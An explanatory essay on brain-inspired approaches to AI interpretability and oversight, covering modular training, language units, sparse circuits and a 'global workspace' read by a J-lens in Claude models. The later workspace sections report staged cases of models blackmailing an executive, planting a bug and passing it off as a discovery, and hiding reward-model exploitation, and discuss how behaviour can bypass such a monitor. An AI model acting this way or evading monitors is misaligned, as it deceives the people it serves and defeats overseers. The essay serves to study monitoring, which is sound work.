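One of the clearest examples in people is the language network, a set of areas mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes these areas as strongly interconnected and selective for language, whether heard or seen. Neuroscientists define the network by what it does, so they have to find it with an experiment called a *localiser*. They scan a person while she reads sentences and then lists of non-words, and pick out the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences.

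Brain damage gives better evidence of independence. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage only in the language areas. Their language is badly impaired, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and ability to work out what others are thinking remain largely intact. Two other brain networks seem to support those abilities. The *multiple demand network* responds more to hard tasks than to easy ones, whatever the subject, and the *theory of mind network* responds when people reason about mental states.

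Face recognition and object recognition show a double dissociation. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported an area on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Some people with damage in or near this area can no longer recognise faces but still recognise most objects, while a patient known as C.K. had great trouble recognising objects but recognised faces normally.

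The language network may not be divided further by function. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) states that the network responds equally to grammar and to word meaning, with no separate region for each, but notes that this view is somewhat controversial.

Recordings from mice are evidence against strict modularity. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which mice either moved or held still after a stimulus. Activity appeared across the entire cortex before a mouse moved, but not when it was going to hold still. A decoder could predict the movement 25 milliseconds in advance from most of the regions imaged.

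So a mouse's visual cortex carries more than visual information. But the decoder doesn't show that the visual cortex helps to choose the movement. The signal may be a copy of the movement command, which would let a visual area correct for how the scene shifts when the animal moves. The brain is better evidence for specialised parts than for independent ones, because an area can specialise in vision and still depend on signals from elsewhere, and specialised parts must exchange results somehow, perhaps through a global workspace.

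### A price on long connections

In a brain, a long connection takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal. An ordinary artificial network has no such costs. Its units have no positions, so two units in the same layer can trade places, along with all their connections, and nothing changes. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this is why brains are modular and artificial networks mostly aren't. Their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, gives each unit a position and charges for connections:

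total loss = prediction error + λ Σ (length × |weight|),

where the sum runs over all connections and λ sets the price. (The full formula includes a smaller charge for each unit's offset.) With λ at 0.001, four connections would cost the following:

| Connection | Length | Weight | Length × weight | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and weak | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Short and strong | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.002 |
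| Long and weak | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0025 |
| Long and strong | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.01 |

The long, strong connection is worth keeping only if the prediction error would rise by more than 0.01 without it.

Small adjustments to the weights can leave a unit far from the units it is strongly connected to, so the method also swaps units occasionally. Suppose two inputs sit at positions 0 and 4, and each connects to the unit above the other with a weight of 2. If the layers are 1 apart and length is horizontal plus vertical distance, each connection has a length of 5, and the total penalty is 20 before multiplying by λ. Swapping the two upper units shortens each connection to 1 and cuts the penalty to 4 without changing what the network computes.

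In one small problem, the network had four inputs and two outputs. One output depended only on the first and third inputs, and the other only on the second and fourth. The trained network split into two separate halves, visible in a diagram. In a similar toy problem, a standard penalty that ignores distance made the network sparse but not modular, and the network predicted less accurately than one trained with the brain-inspired wiring cost.

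In most cases, performance fell only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, but the error on one formula rose about elevenfold, from a very low base.

Parts of a network that look separate aren't always modules that can be removed safely. A network trained on clock arithmetic, with a clock of 59 hours, had three distinct branches, and removing one reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the branch. All three contribute to the same answer, and Liu and colleagues compare them to voters who correct one another's errors.

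Researchers came to understand some of these networks completely. One classified points into two crescents with only six useful hidden units. The researchers removed its weights one at a time, watched the boundary between the classes move, and wrote out the whole network as a single formula. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether wiring costs also help a program find the units behind a behaviour. The program copied activations from an image of an 8 into the network's processing of a 3 to find the units that detect closed loops. Nainani reports that it found better, smaller sets of units, and found them faster, in networks trained with wiring costs. But this was again a small network reading handwritten digits, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether training with wiring costs works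 on larger problems.

*Topographic* models apply a related idea at a larger scale. They arrange units on a simulated sheet of brain tissue so that units with similar responses lie close together. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) presents Topo-Omni, a topographic model that handles several kinds of input, including text. Localisers borrowed from neuroscience found regions in it that respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words, to hard mathematical tasks than to easier ones, and to stories about other people's thoughts than to control texts.

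These preferences vary greatly in strength. The study measures strength by *d′*, the gap between a region's average responses to the two kinds of input, in units of their typical spread. The value was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for hard tasks and 0.15 for other people's thoughts. If the responses follow bell curves, someone guessing the kind of input from a single response would be right about 76 per cent of the time for language but only 53 per cent for thoughts, barely better than chance. All three results are highly significant statistically because each region has around 600 units, enough to detect even a faint preference. The regions have a location, and the language region is clearly specialised. But a preference does not show whether a region works independently, which takes an intervention to test.

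### Language units and brain-inspired experts

Ordinary language models may have specialised parts that nobody designed. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues looked for such parts in 18 models using a localiser, a test neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They presented each model with 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long, and selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to non-words. A Llama model with 32 layers of 4,096 units had 131,072 units to compare.

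Such a procedure always returns a top 1 per cent, whether or not the model has anything like a language network, so the selection needs a further test. In ten of the models, the researchers ablated the selected units and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units. Mistral 7B could still complete "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing 1 per cent of its units at random, but it repeated the word "fool" after losing its top 1 per cent of language units. Removing only the top 0.125 per cent, about 160 units in the Llama model, had a large effect on tests of language, while random removals of that size had a small one.

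The language units were spread over many layers rather than grouped in one place. Their specialisation is well supported, since they responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, and removing a few hurt some language tasks much more than others. Their independence is harder to establish, because a text model takes in every problem and gives every answer through language, whereas a person who has lost her language can still do sums on paper. Comparing the language units with random units is also a fairly easy test. A stricter one would remove units that are as active as the language units but don't respond more to sentences.

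Localisers for reasoning and theory of mind were less successful. Removing the units they identified caused a specific loss in only three models for reasoning and four for theory of mind. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) had more consistent results at a finer scale. They located the units most responsive to each of 67 features of English grammar in seven models, and found that the models' grammatical performance depended on those units.

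Instead of looking for specialised parts, a developer can build them. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided each layer of a pretrained language model into four *experts*, which are sub-networks that each process some of the tokens. The Language, Logic and Social experts correspond to the three brain networks described above. The World expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people daydream, remember or imagine the future. A small network called a router chooses an expert for each token. Training has three stages:

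1. The experts train on a small set of examples chosen to give each one its speciality.
2. The experts stay fixed while the router learns from the same examples which expert to use.
3. The whole model trains on a large, general set of instructions and answers.

The experts kept their specialities through the third stage. Arithmetic went mostly to the Logic expert and social questions to the Social expert. Removing the Logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics tests, while removing the Social expert improved the scores slightly. So people who know the experts' names can roughly predict the effect of removing one. These predictions are less accurate on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, where some groups of questions relied on one expert and others on several. A user can also steer the model by favouring one expert over another.

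The model showed no clear loss in performance. It matched or beat comparable models, including an ordinary one without experts, on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and its choices in classic psychology experiments were more like people's. Some of its best scores are likely inflated, because on the broad tests the researchers also report the highest score they obtained with up to one expert removed, and picking the best of several versions after seeing the results tends to make a method look better than it is. The models whose expert-removal comparisons appear on the project's main page were also small, with one and three billion weights.

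The model's four categories came from brain networks, and examples chosen for each category then trained the experts to specialise. A division into, say, law, medicine, code and conversation might have worked as well, so it is unclear how much the brain contributed. Comparing the two models would bear directly on premise 5. The experts also matched the brain only partly. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' 2025 version, the localisers for language and hard tasks mostly picked out units in the Language and Logic experts, but the theory of mind localiser did not pick out the Social expert. The researchers suspect that this localiser had too few test items.

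### Predictive coding and a separate world model

Rao and colleagues propose dividing an AI system by the role each part plays in acting, rather than by subject. They start from *predictive coding*, a theory of how the cortex perceives and learns. It treats the cortex as a stack of levels:

1. Each level predicts the activity of the level below.
2. The lower level sends back the error, which is the difference between the prediction and what actually happened.
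3. The higher level uses the error at once to correct its estimate of what is out there. It also uses it slowly, to adjust its connections so that later predictions improve.

Suppose one level estimates that a cup is 10 centimetres away, but the signal from the eyes indicates 14. If the two are equally reliable, the estimate moves to 12. In good light, the signal might be three times as reliable as the estimate, which would then move to 13. Neuroscientists have found cells in the visual and auditory cortex that encode predictions or errors, as the theory requires.

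Language models also learn by predicting their next input, but Rao and colleagues argue that these models lack three things found in newer versions of the theory. The models' predictions aren't tied to actions, so a model can write that an avocado is soft without ever having pressed one. The models also don't build complex tasks from a hierarchy of reusable parts, and they have no proper *episodic memory*, which is memory for particular events.

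In the proposed design, a world model predicts what will happen, and separate *policy networks* choose actions. Both are hierarchies. At the top, "go to the shop" might be a single action, which sets the policy for the level below, where the actions are walking to the door and driving. Each time a policy network chooses an action, it sends a copy of the command to the world model, much as the mouse's cortex seems to receive a signal about a coming movement. The world model predicts the result, and the system compares that prediction with what actually happens. A mismatch might show that something the system had generated was implausible. An existing language model could form one part of the hierarchy, or it could stay outside and describe the world model's state in words.

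The memory would sit at the top, as the hippocampus does in the brain's hierarchy. Many language models can already look up documents while they answer, but this system could also store its own experiences, perhaps choosing those it had predicted badly. In an offline phase modelled on sleep, it would replay fragments of stored episodes in new combinations and learn from them. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2025 workshop, identifies the same gap. It says that attempts to keep training language models after their initial training degrade what they learned before. The report leaves open how much separation AI needs between language and reasoning.

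Such divisions could help an overseer, who could use the world model to predict an action's consequences before the system took it, read what the system had stored about a user, and delete false entries. But an attacker could plant instructions in a writable memory, and a system that retrains itself every night may no longer behave as it did in testing.

Rao and colleagues proposed this system but did not build it, so no one has measured its cost or how well people can predict or edit it. Researchers had earlier built small systems based on the underlying theory, which learned to break objects into parts and to navigate with plans at several levels.

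The brain evidence also fits the design less well than it first appears to. The mouse recordings show actions influencing nearly every area, and in the theory each area of cortex both makes predictions and chooses actions. Neither suggests that one part of the brain only predicts and another only acts. The strict separation comes from engineering, and Rao and colleagues support it by noting that it helped an artificial system reuse its world model on new tasks.

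One of their arguments for the design was that models that reason step by step generalise poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The leading models' scores have risen a great deal since December 2025, so low scores on these puzzles are no longer a reason to want the design, though it might still have other advantages.

### A tidy part with opaque contents

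Suppose a model's Social expert handles everything to do with other people's minds. It works out that a user is upset and finds something kind to say, but it also works out what a user doesn't know and how to keep it from him. An overseer who sees the router send a sentence to this expert learns that the model is dealing with someone's state of mind, but not whether it is about to comfort him or deceive him. Removing the expert would stop both. Even if the expert were perfectly specialised and independent, she would still have to examine the ordinary neural network inside it.

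A modular structure shows an overseer where to look, but the overseer still has to interpret what is there. Jonas and Kording studied a computer chip whose separate parts had well-defined jobs, and their methods still failed to explain how it worked. Even when a model's representations are readable, its computations can be hard to interpret, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish. Two components that never interact in practice can appear strongly connected, which suggests a function they don't have.

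People can also understand systems that aren't modular. Some of the best evidence comes from work that wasn't based on the brain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace. They then looked for the *circuit* behind each of 20 simple behaviours, the smallest set of units and connections that could still produce it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models that predicted text equally well.

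One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Much later, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit uses 12 units and only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, so people can follow it even though it isn't isolated.

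Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This method is unreliable because one bracket among 5 tokens gives the same average as two among 10. They predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and lead the model to write only one closing bracket, and that stray brackets in an earlier comment would lead it to write two for a simple list. Both predictions were right, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

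The researchers then tried editing a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a different behaviour had a weaker effect.

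The sparse models behind these successes have far greater drawbacks than any of the brain-inspired methods. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the leading models.

Small circuits can also mislead. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from February 2026, repeated the method on simple English sentences and again mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models. But the procedure for cutting a model down to a circuit also found one for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. That circuit needed only about 30 units to exceed 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the examples used for cutting always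 paired a man with a woman. Many of the resulting circuits chose whichever pronoun did not match the second name. The full model did not do this, since it was right 81 per cent of the time when both names were of the same sex. The post attributes these failures to the cutting procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is sound.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided that procedure by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe what those places had in common. To check a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied. A good description should recover most of the lost performance, and it had to keep doing so on new text.

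| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps here, but most of the remaining weights in the sparse models still have no such description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, without fully explaining what it does.

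On toy problems, wiring costs did better than a plain penalty for sparsity. None of these studies compares wiring costs with OpenAI's stricter form of sparsity in a language model, so it is still unclear which works better there. So far, weight sparsity has done more to let people predict a language model's mistakes, while the brain-inspired experts have given people coarse control with little or no loss in performance. The two could be combined, and Gao and colleagues are interested in sparse models with experts, mainly for efficiency and interpretability.

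Their other suggestion is to train a sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour in a leading model, such as deception or refusal, and connect the two models with bridges. Researchers would then not have to explain everything the leading model does. It is uncertain whether such behaviour has a circuit small enough to understand. In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 announcement of the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

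## The global workspace

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that specialised processes in the brain share their results through a *global workspace*, a limited-capacity store that broadcasts its contents to the other processes. Processes such as vision, language and movement run side by side, mostly without our awareness, and compete to get their results into the store. Suppose a woman smells smoke while she is reading. Once the smell wins the competition, she can name it, remember the pan on the hob and decide to get up. In Baars's theory, being conscious of the smell means having it broadcast in this way. She can report it because the broadcast reaches the processes that produce speech.

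*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural version of the theory that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed. In this version, the workspace is a network of neurons with long connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex. The network amplifies one representation, keeps it active and shares it across the cortex.

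### Evidence from brains

Experimenters often show stimuli so faint or brief that people notice them only some of the time. When people notice a stimulus, brain activity suddenly grows about a quarter of a second after it appears and spreads through the prefrontal cortex and many other areas. Dehaene and Naccache call this *ignition*. An unnoticed stimulus produces only a small, brief wave of activity in specialised areas. At the threshold, the same stimulus produces one response or the other, with little in between. The workspace also seems to have little capacity, since people absorbed in one task can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk past.

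Most of this evidence comes from experiments that rely on people's reports of what they experience. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995 that such experiments may reveal how the brain reports an experience rather than how it has one.

A more direct challenge came from an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on the experiments and each theory's predictions. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the neural workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system's parts act as a whole and places it mainly in the back of the cortex. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at clearly visible pictures. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of ignition when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, but the second burst was mostly missing. The prefrontal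 cortex also carried information about only some aspects of what people saw. Nor did the researchers find the lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex that integrated information theorists had predicted.

These results count against the theory's account of where and when the workspace operates. The safety argument depends on a different claim in the theory, that flexible behaviour, unlike routine behaviour, needs a shared channel.

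### Attention, working memory and written reasoning

People easily confuse a workspace with three related things. Imagine someone multiplying 17 by 6 in her head in a noisy café. *Attention* selects the sum over the conversation at the next table. *Working memory* keeps 60, the product of 10 and 6, while she works out that 7 times 6 is 42. The workspace holds whatever she can use for any purpose at that moment, whether to add it, say it or doubt it. On some accounts, temporary changes in the connections between neurons can store an item in working memory with no ongoing activity, so an item can be in memory without being in the workspace. (The attention step in a transformer is something else again.)

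If she wrote "60 + 42" on a napkin, the note would resemble a *chain of thought*, the text that many language models write before they answer. Anyone can read a chain of thought, but a model can also work out intermediate results without writing them down. An overseer has to look inside the network to see those results.

### The argument for watching a shared channel

Suppose an AI agent plans to hide a failed test from its user. It has to combine what it knows about the test, the user and what the user is likely to check. If those pieces come together in one narrow channel, an overseer could watch the channel instead of the whole network. The argument has four steps:

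1. Flexible behaviour, such as carrying out a new plan, requires many processes to share intermediate results.
2. In the system in question, those results pass through one narrow channel.
3. An overseer can read the channel correctly and recognise signs of danger in it.
4. The behaviour that worries her is flexible, so it has to use the channel.

Developers can try to secure the second step by building the channel themselves. In 2021 Anirudh Goyal and colleagues gave networks a shared workspace with a few slots. Specialised parts of each network competed to write to the slots, and all of them could read the contents. This improved performance on several visual reasoning tasks. In 2025 Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built a system that adds two digits by passing information through a workspace. A controller learned to send one digit to a module that adds 1, repeat this as often as necessary,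 and then send the total to an output module. The system was smaller than the standard networks it was compared with and did better on sums absent from its training. An observer could in principle follow the running total, but a test on single-digit addition is little evidence of whether people could monitor a large system this way.

### A workspace in Claude

The alternative is to look for a channel that training has already produced. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report finding one in Anthropic's Claude models. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

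They started from reportability, and looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations alters the activations at the final layer, and averaged the result:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*),

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The average runs over tokens and over 1,000 texts. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by *J*(ℓ) and apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of effects.

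The lens averages the effect of each change across texts. Suppose a small change raises the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three texts. The average is 2, so the change generally makes the model more likely to output "spider". Another change might raise the score by 6 in one text and lower it by 3 in each of the other two. Its average is zero, so the lens filters it out.

The J-lens gives each token a direction in the activations of each layer. The *J-space* consists of the activation patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the J-space behaves like a workspace, mostly by swapping one concept's direction for another's:

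| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model picks a sport, say, and the researchers swap in a different one | The new item was among the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
| Reasoning | Swap the unstated middle step of a two-step question | The answer changed to match in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Broadcast | Make the same swap, such as China for France, under several different questions | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
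| Limited capacity | Count the directions active above chance | About 25 at a time, accounting for at most 10% of the variation in activations |

One of the two-step questions was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

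To test whether such swaps work equally well outside the J-space, the researchers built representations of the middle steps without using the J-lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 per cent of trials, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

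Instructions also changed what appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the readout showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Readable content appeared only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. In earlier layers the readout was mostly noise, and the last few layers represented the word the model was about to produce.

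### How far the parallel goes

Dehaene and Naccache initially objected that the study had not shown ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between the model and the brain, whose workspace depends on loops of activity that a transformer lacks while it processes a single token. They also doubt that 25 active directions amount to 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once in all the layers combined, and one or two in any single layer.

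Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream. The next layer amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but the J-lens selects directions that affect later output, so one would expect them to be influential. Separate mechanisms might make different representations available, in which case an overseer would have several channels to watch, and the J-lens might cover only some of them.

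Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared working memory, and regards the J-lens as a useful but imperfect way to read it. Anthropic invited all three replies, but Nanda's replication at least shows that the effect isn't limited to Anthropic's models. Monitoring a workspace doesn't depend on whether it would make a machine conscious, which researchers dispute.

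### What a monitor could see

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that the executive planning to shut it down is having an affair. While the model was still reading, the readout included "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words that marked the situation as artificial. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. An overseer who saw only the original behaviour would have trusted the model too much, although it still refused to blackmail in most runs after the change, often on ethical grounds.

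In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout when the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception.

The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model's readouts. The researchers already knew the hidden goal, so they knew which words to look for. An overseer who didn't know the goal could easily miss "bias" in a list of 25 words.

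False alarms are likely too. Mentioning a concept can bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it, and telling the model to ignore a concept makes it appear more often than giving no instruction. A monitor that looked for "blackmail" might therefore react to a model summarising a crime novel. Nanda expects many false positives and thinks auditors will mainly use the tool to generate hypotheses to check. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using it to flag records for review, but do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring.

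### What can bypass the channel

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest, because much human behaviour doesn't depend on the workspace. People with *blindsight*, caused by damage to the visual cortex, can guess an object's location more accurately than chance while reporting that they see nothing. Someone who monitored only what such a patient could report would miss information that was guiding the patient's choices.

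Language models show a similar split. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout during all of these tasks, so the J-lens, like a probe, can pick up information that the model isn't using for its current task.

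Information can also guide the model's behaviour without appearing in the readout. To break lines at the right width, the model has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared while it did this, and swapping the directions that represent numbers left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer.

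To test how much the model depends on the channel overall, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Most predictions of ordinary text changed relatively little. Even the heaviest removal barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, judge whether a review was favourable, or find an answer in a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text held information that the J-space would otherwise have held. Overseers therefore have reason to monitor both the written steps and the J-space.

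These results support the first two steps for some kinds of reasoning, but an overseer can't tell from them whether a dangerous behaviour will need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict this for a new task. *No Space Like J-Space*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the study defines automatic processing only as processing that doesn't need the J-space. The claim that only automatic behaviour escapes the monitor is then true by definition, so it offers no reassurance.

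The J-lens may also miss part of the channel. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not show up at all. The readout is also an unordered list, so "user", "deceive" and "attacker" could mean that the model intends to deceive the user or that it has noticed an attacker doing so. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts and don't yet know what determines which information enters the J-space.

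With practice, a model might carry out a harmful behaviour without it showing in the readout, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility, and one of their experiments bears on it. They used 40 ordinary coding requests to compare four stages of a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the readout before this training. They appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating, and became more common after it had practised programming tasks and learned to cheat, so in this case practice made the warning signs more common. They became less common after safety training, which only partly removed the bad behaviour. But half of the requests gave the model no test to cheat on, so the words may reflect a general disposition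 rather than the steps by which it cheats. To find out, researchers would have to remove the directions corresponding to these words while the model was cheating and see whether it stopped.

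## Innate drives and learned goals

A workspace can hold the thought of a meal or a finished essay, but something else has to make either worth pursuing. Animals' genes give them *innate drives*, which make some things rewarding without learning, such as food when they are hungry, warmth and company. People also want things that did not exist when these drives evolved, such as a driving licence or the respect of other chemists. AI developers face a similar gap between the simple rewards they can easily specify and the goals they want a system to have, such as being considerate.

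### Learning from surprise

In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn from the *reward-prediction error*, the difference between how well things went and how well it expected them to go. At each step the error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(current state),

where *r* is the reward that arrives, γ is the discount, and *V* is the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that the agent expects from then on. If δ is positive, the agent raises the value of the state it has just left. If δ is negative, it lowers it.

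Suppose a monkey hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets juice worth 10. The discount factor is 0.9, all values start at zero, and each error changes the value of the earlier state by half the error. The tone comes at unpredictable moments, so the value of the state before it stays near zero.

| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 |
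| Second | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| After long training | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 8.1 | 0 | −10 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and it raises the value of the light to 5. On the second trial, the light therefore produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the juice produces an error of only 10 − 5 = 5. After long training, the light is worth 10 and the tone 9. The monkey now expects both the light and the juice, so only the tone is a surprise, with an error of 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1.

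In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine-releasing neurons in the monkey midbrain behave much like the prediction errors used in reinforcement learning. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. After training, they fire at the cue that predicts the juice instead, and they fire less than usual when the expected juice fails to come. Brain imaging has found similar signals in people. Later work suggests that dopamine neurons also carry information about several kinds of reward. Mineault and colleagues call the link between reinforcement learning and the brain's reward circuits one of the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research, writing in the magazine Asterisk, describes DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games as partly a digital echo of dopamine-based learning.

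The formula takes *r* as given. The experimenter supplies the juice, but juice is a reward only because something in the monkey's brain treats it as one. Mineault and colleagues point out that the brain's rewards have many components, including water, sleep, affection and parental care. These rewards change over a lifetime, and many are *homeostatic*, meaning they shrink as the need is met. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but hardly rewarding after a few glasses.

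The diminishing reward from homeostatic drives could matter for safety. In one thought experiment, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into paperclips, including its makers. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an agent with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from each additional paperclip, which would probably prevent the catastrophe.

### A learner with a built-in teacher

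Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory of where the brain's rewards come from. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume. Its outputs are useless at first, but over the animal's lifetime it learns to model the world and make plans. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its rules are mostly innate, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals. On this theory, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to talk largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

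The steering subsystem also does its own sensory processing. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, since the shape may be a hawk. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual area separate from the visual cortex, detects the shape. The visual cortex could not provide the trigger for such a reflex. It learns its categories from experience, so genes cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will represent hawks.

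The same difficulty arises for goals. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. The shame includes an innate negative signal, but no innate circuit can contain the concept of an admired scientist. Byrnes therefore needs some way for learned concepts to set off innate reactions, and he proposes circuits that he calls *Thought Assessors*. In the case of a fear of spiders, they would work as follows:

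1. A large spider scuttles past. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to the movement and makes the heart race.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict this reaction.
3. It compares its prediction with what happened. Neurons whose activity helped to predict the reaction keep their influence on it, and the others lose theirs.
4. Later, the words "there's one behind you" activate the concept of a spider. The Thought Assessor predicts a racing heart, and the steering subsystem responds to the prediction although no spider is in view.

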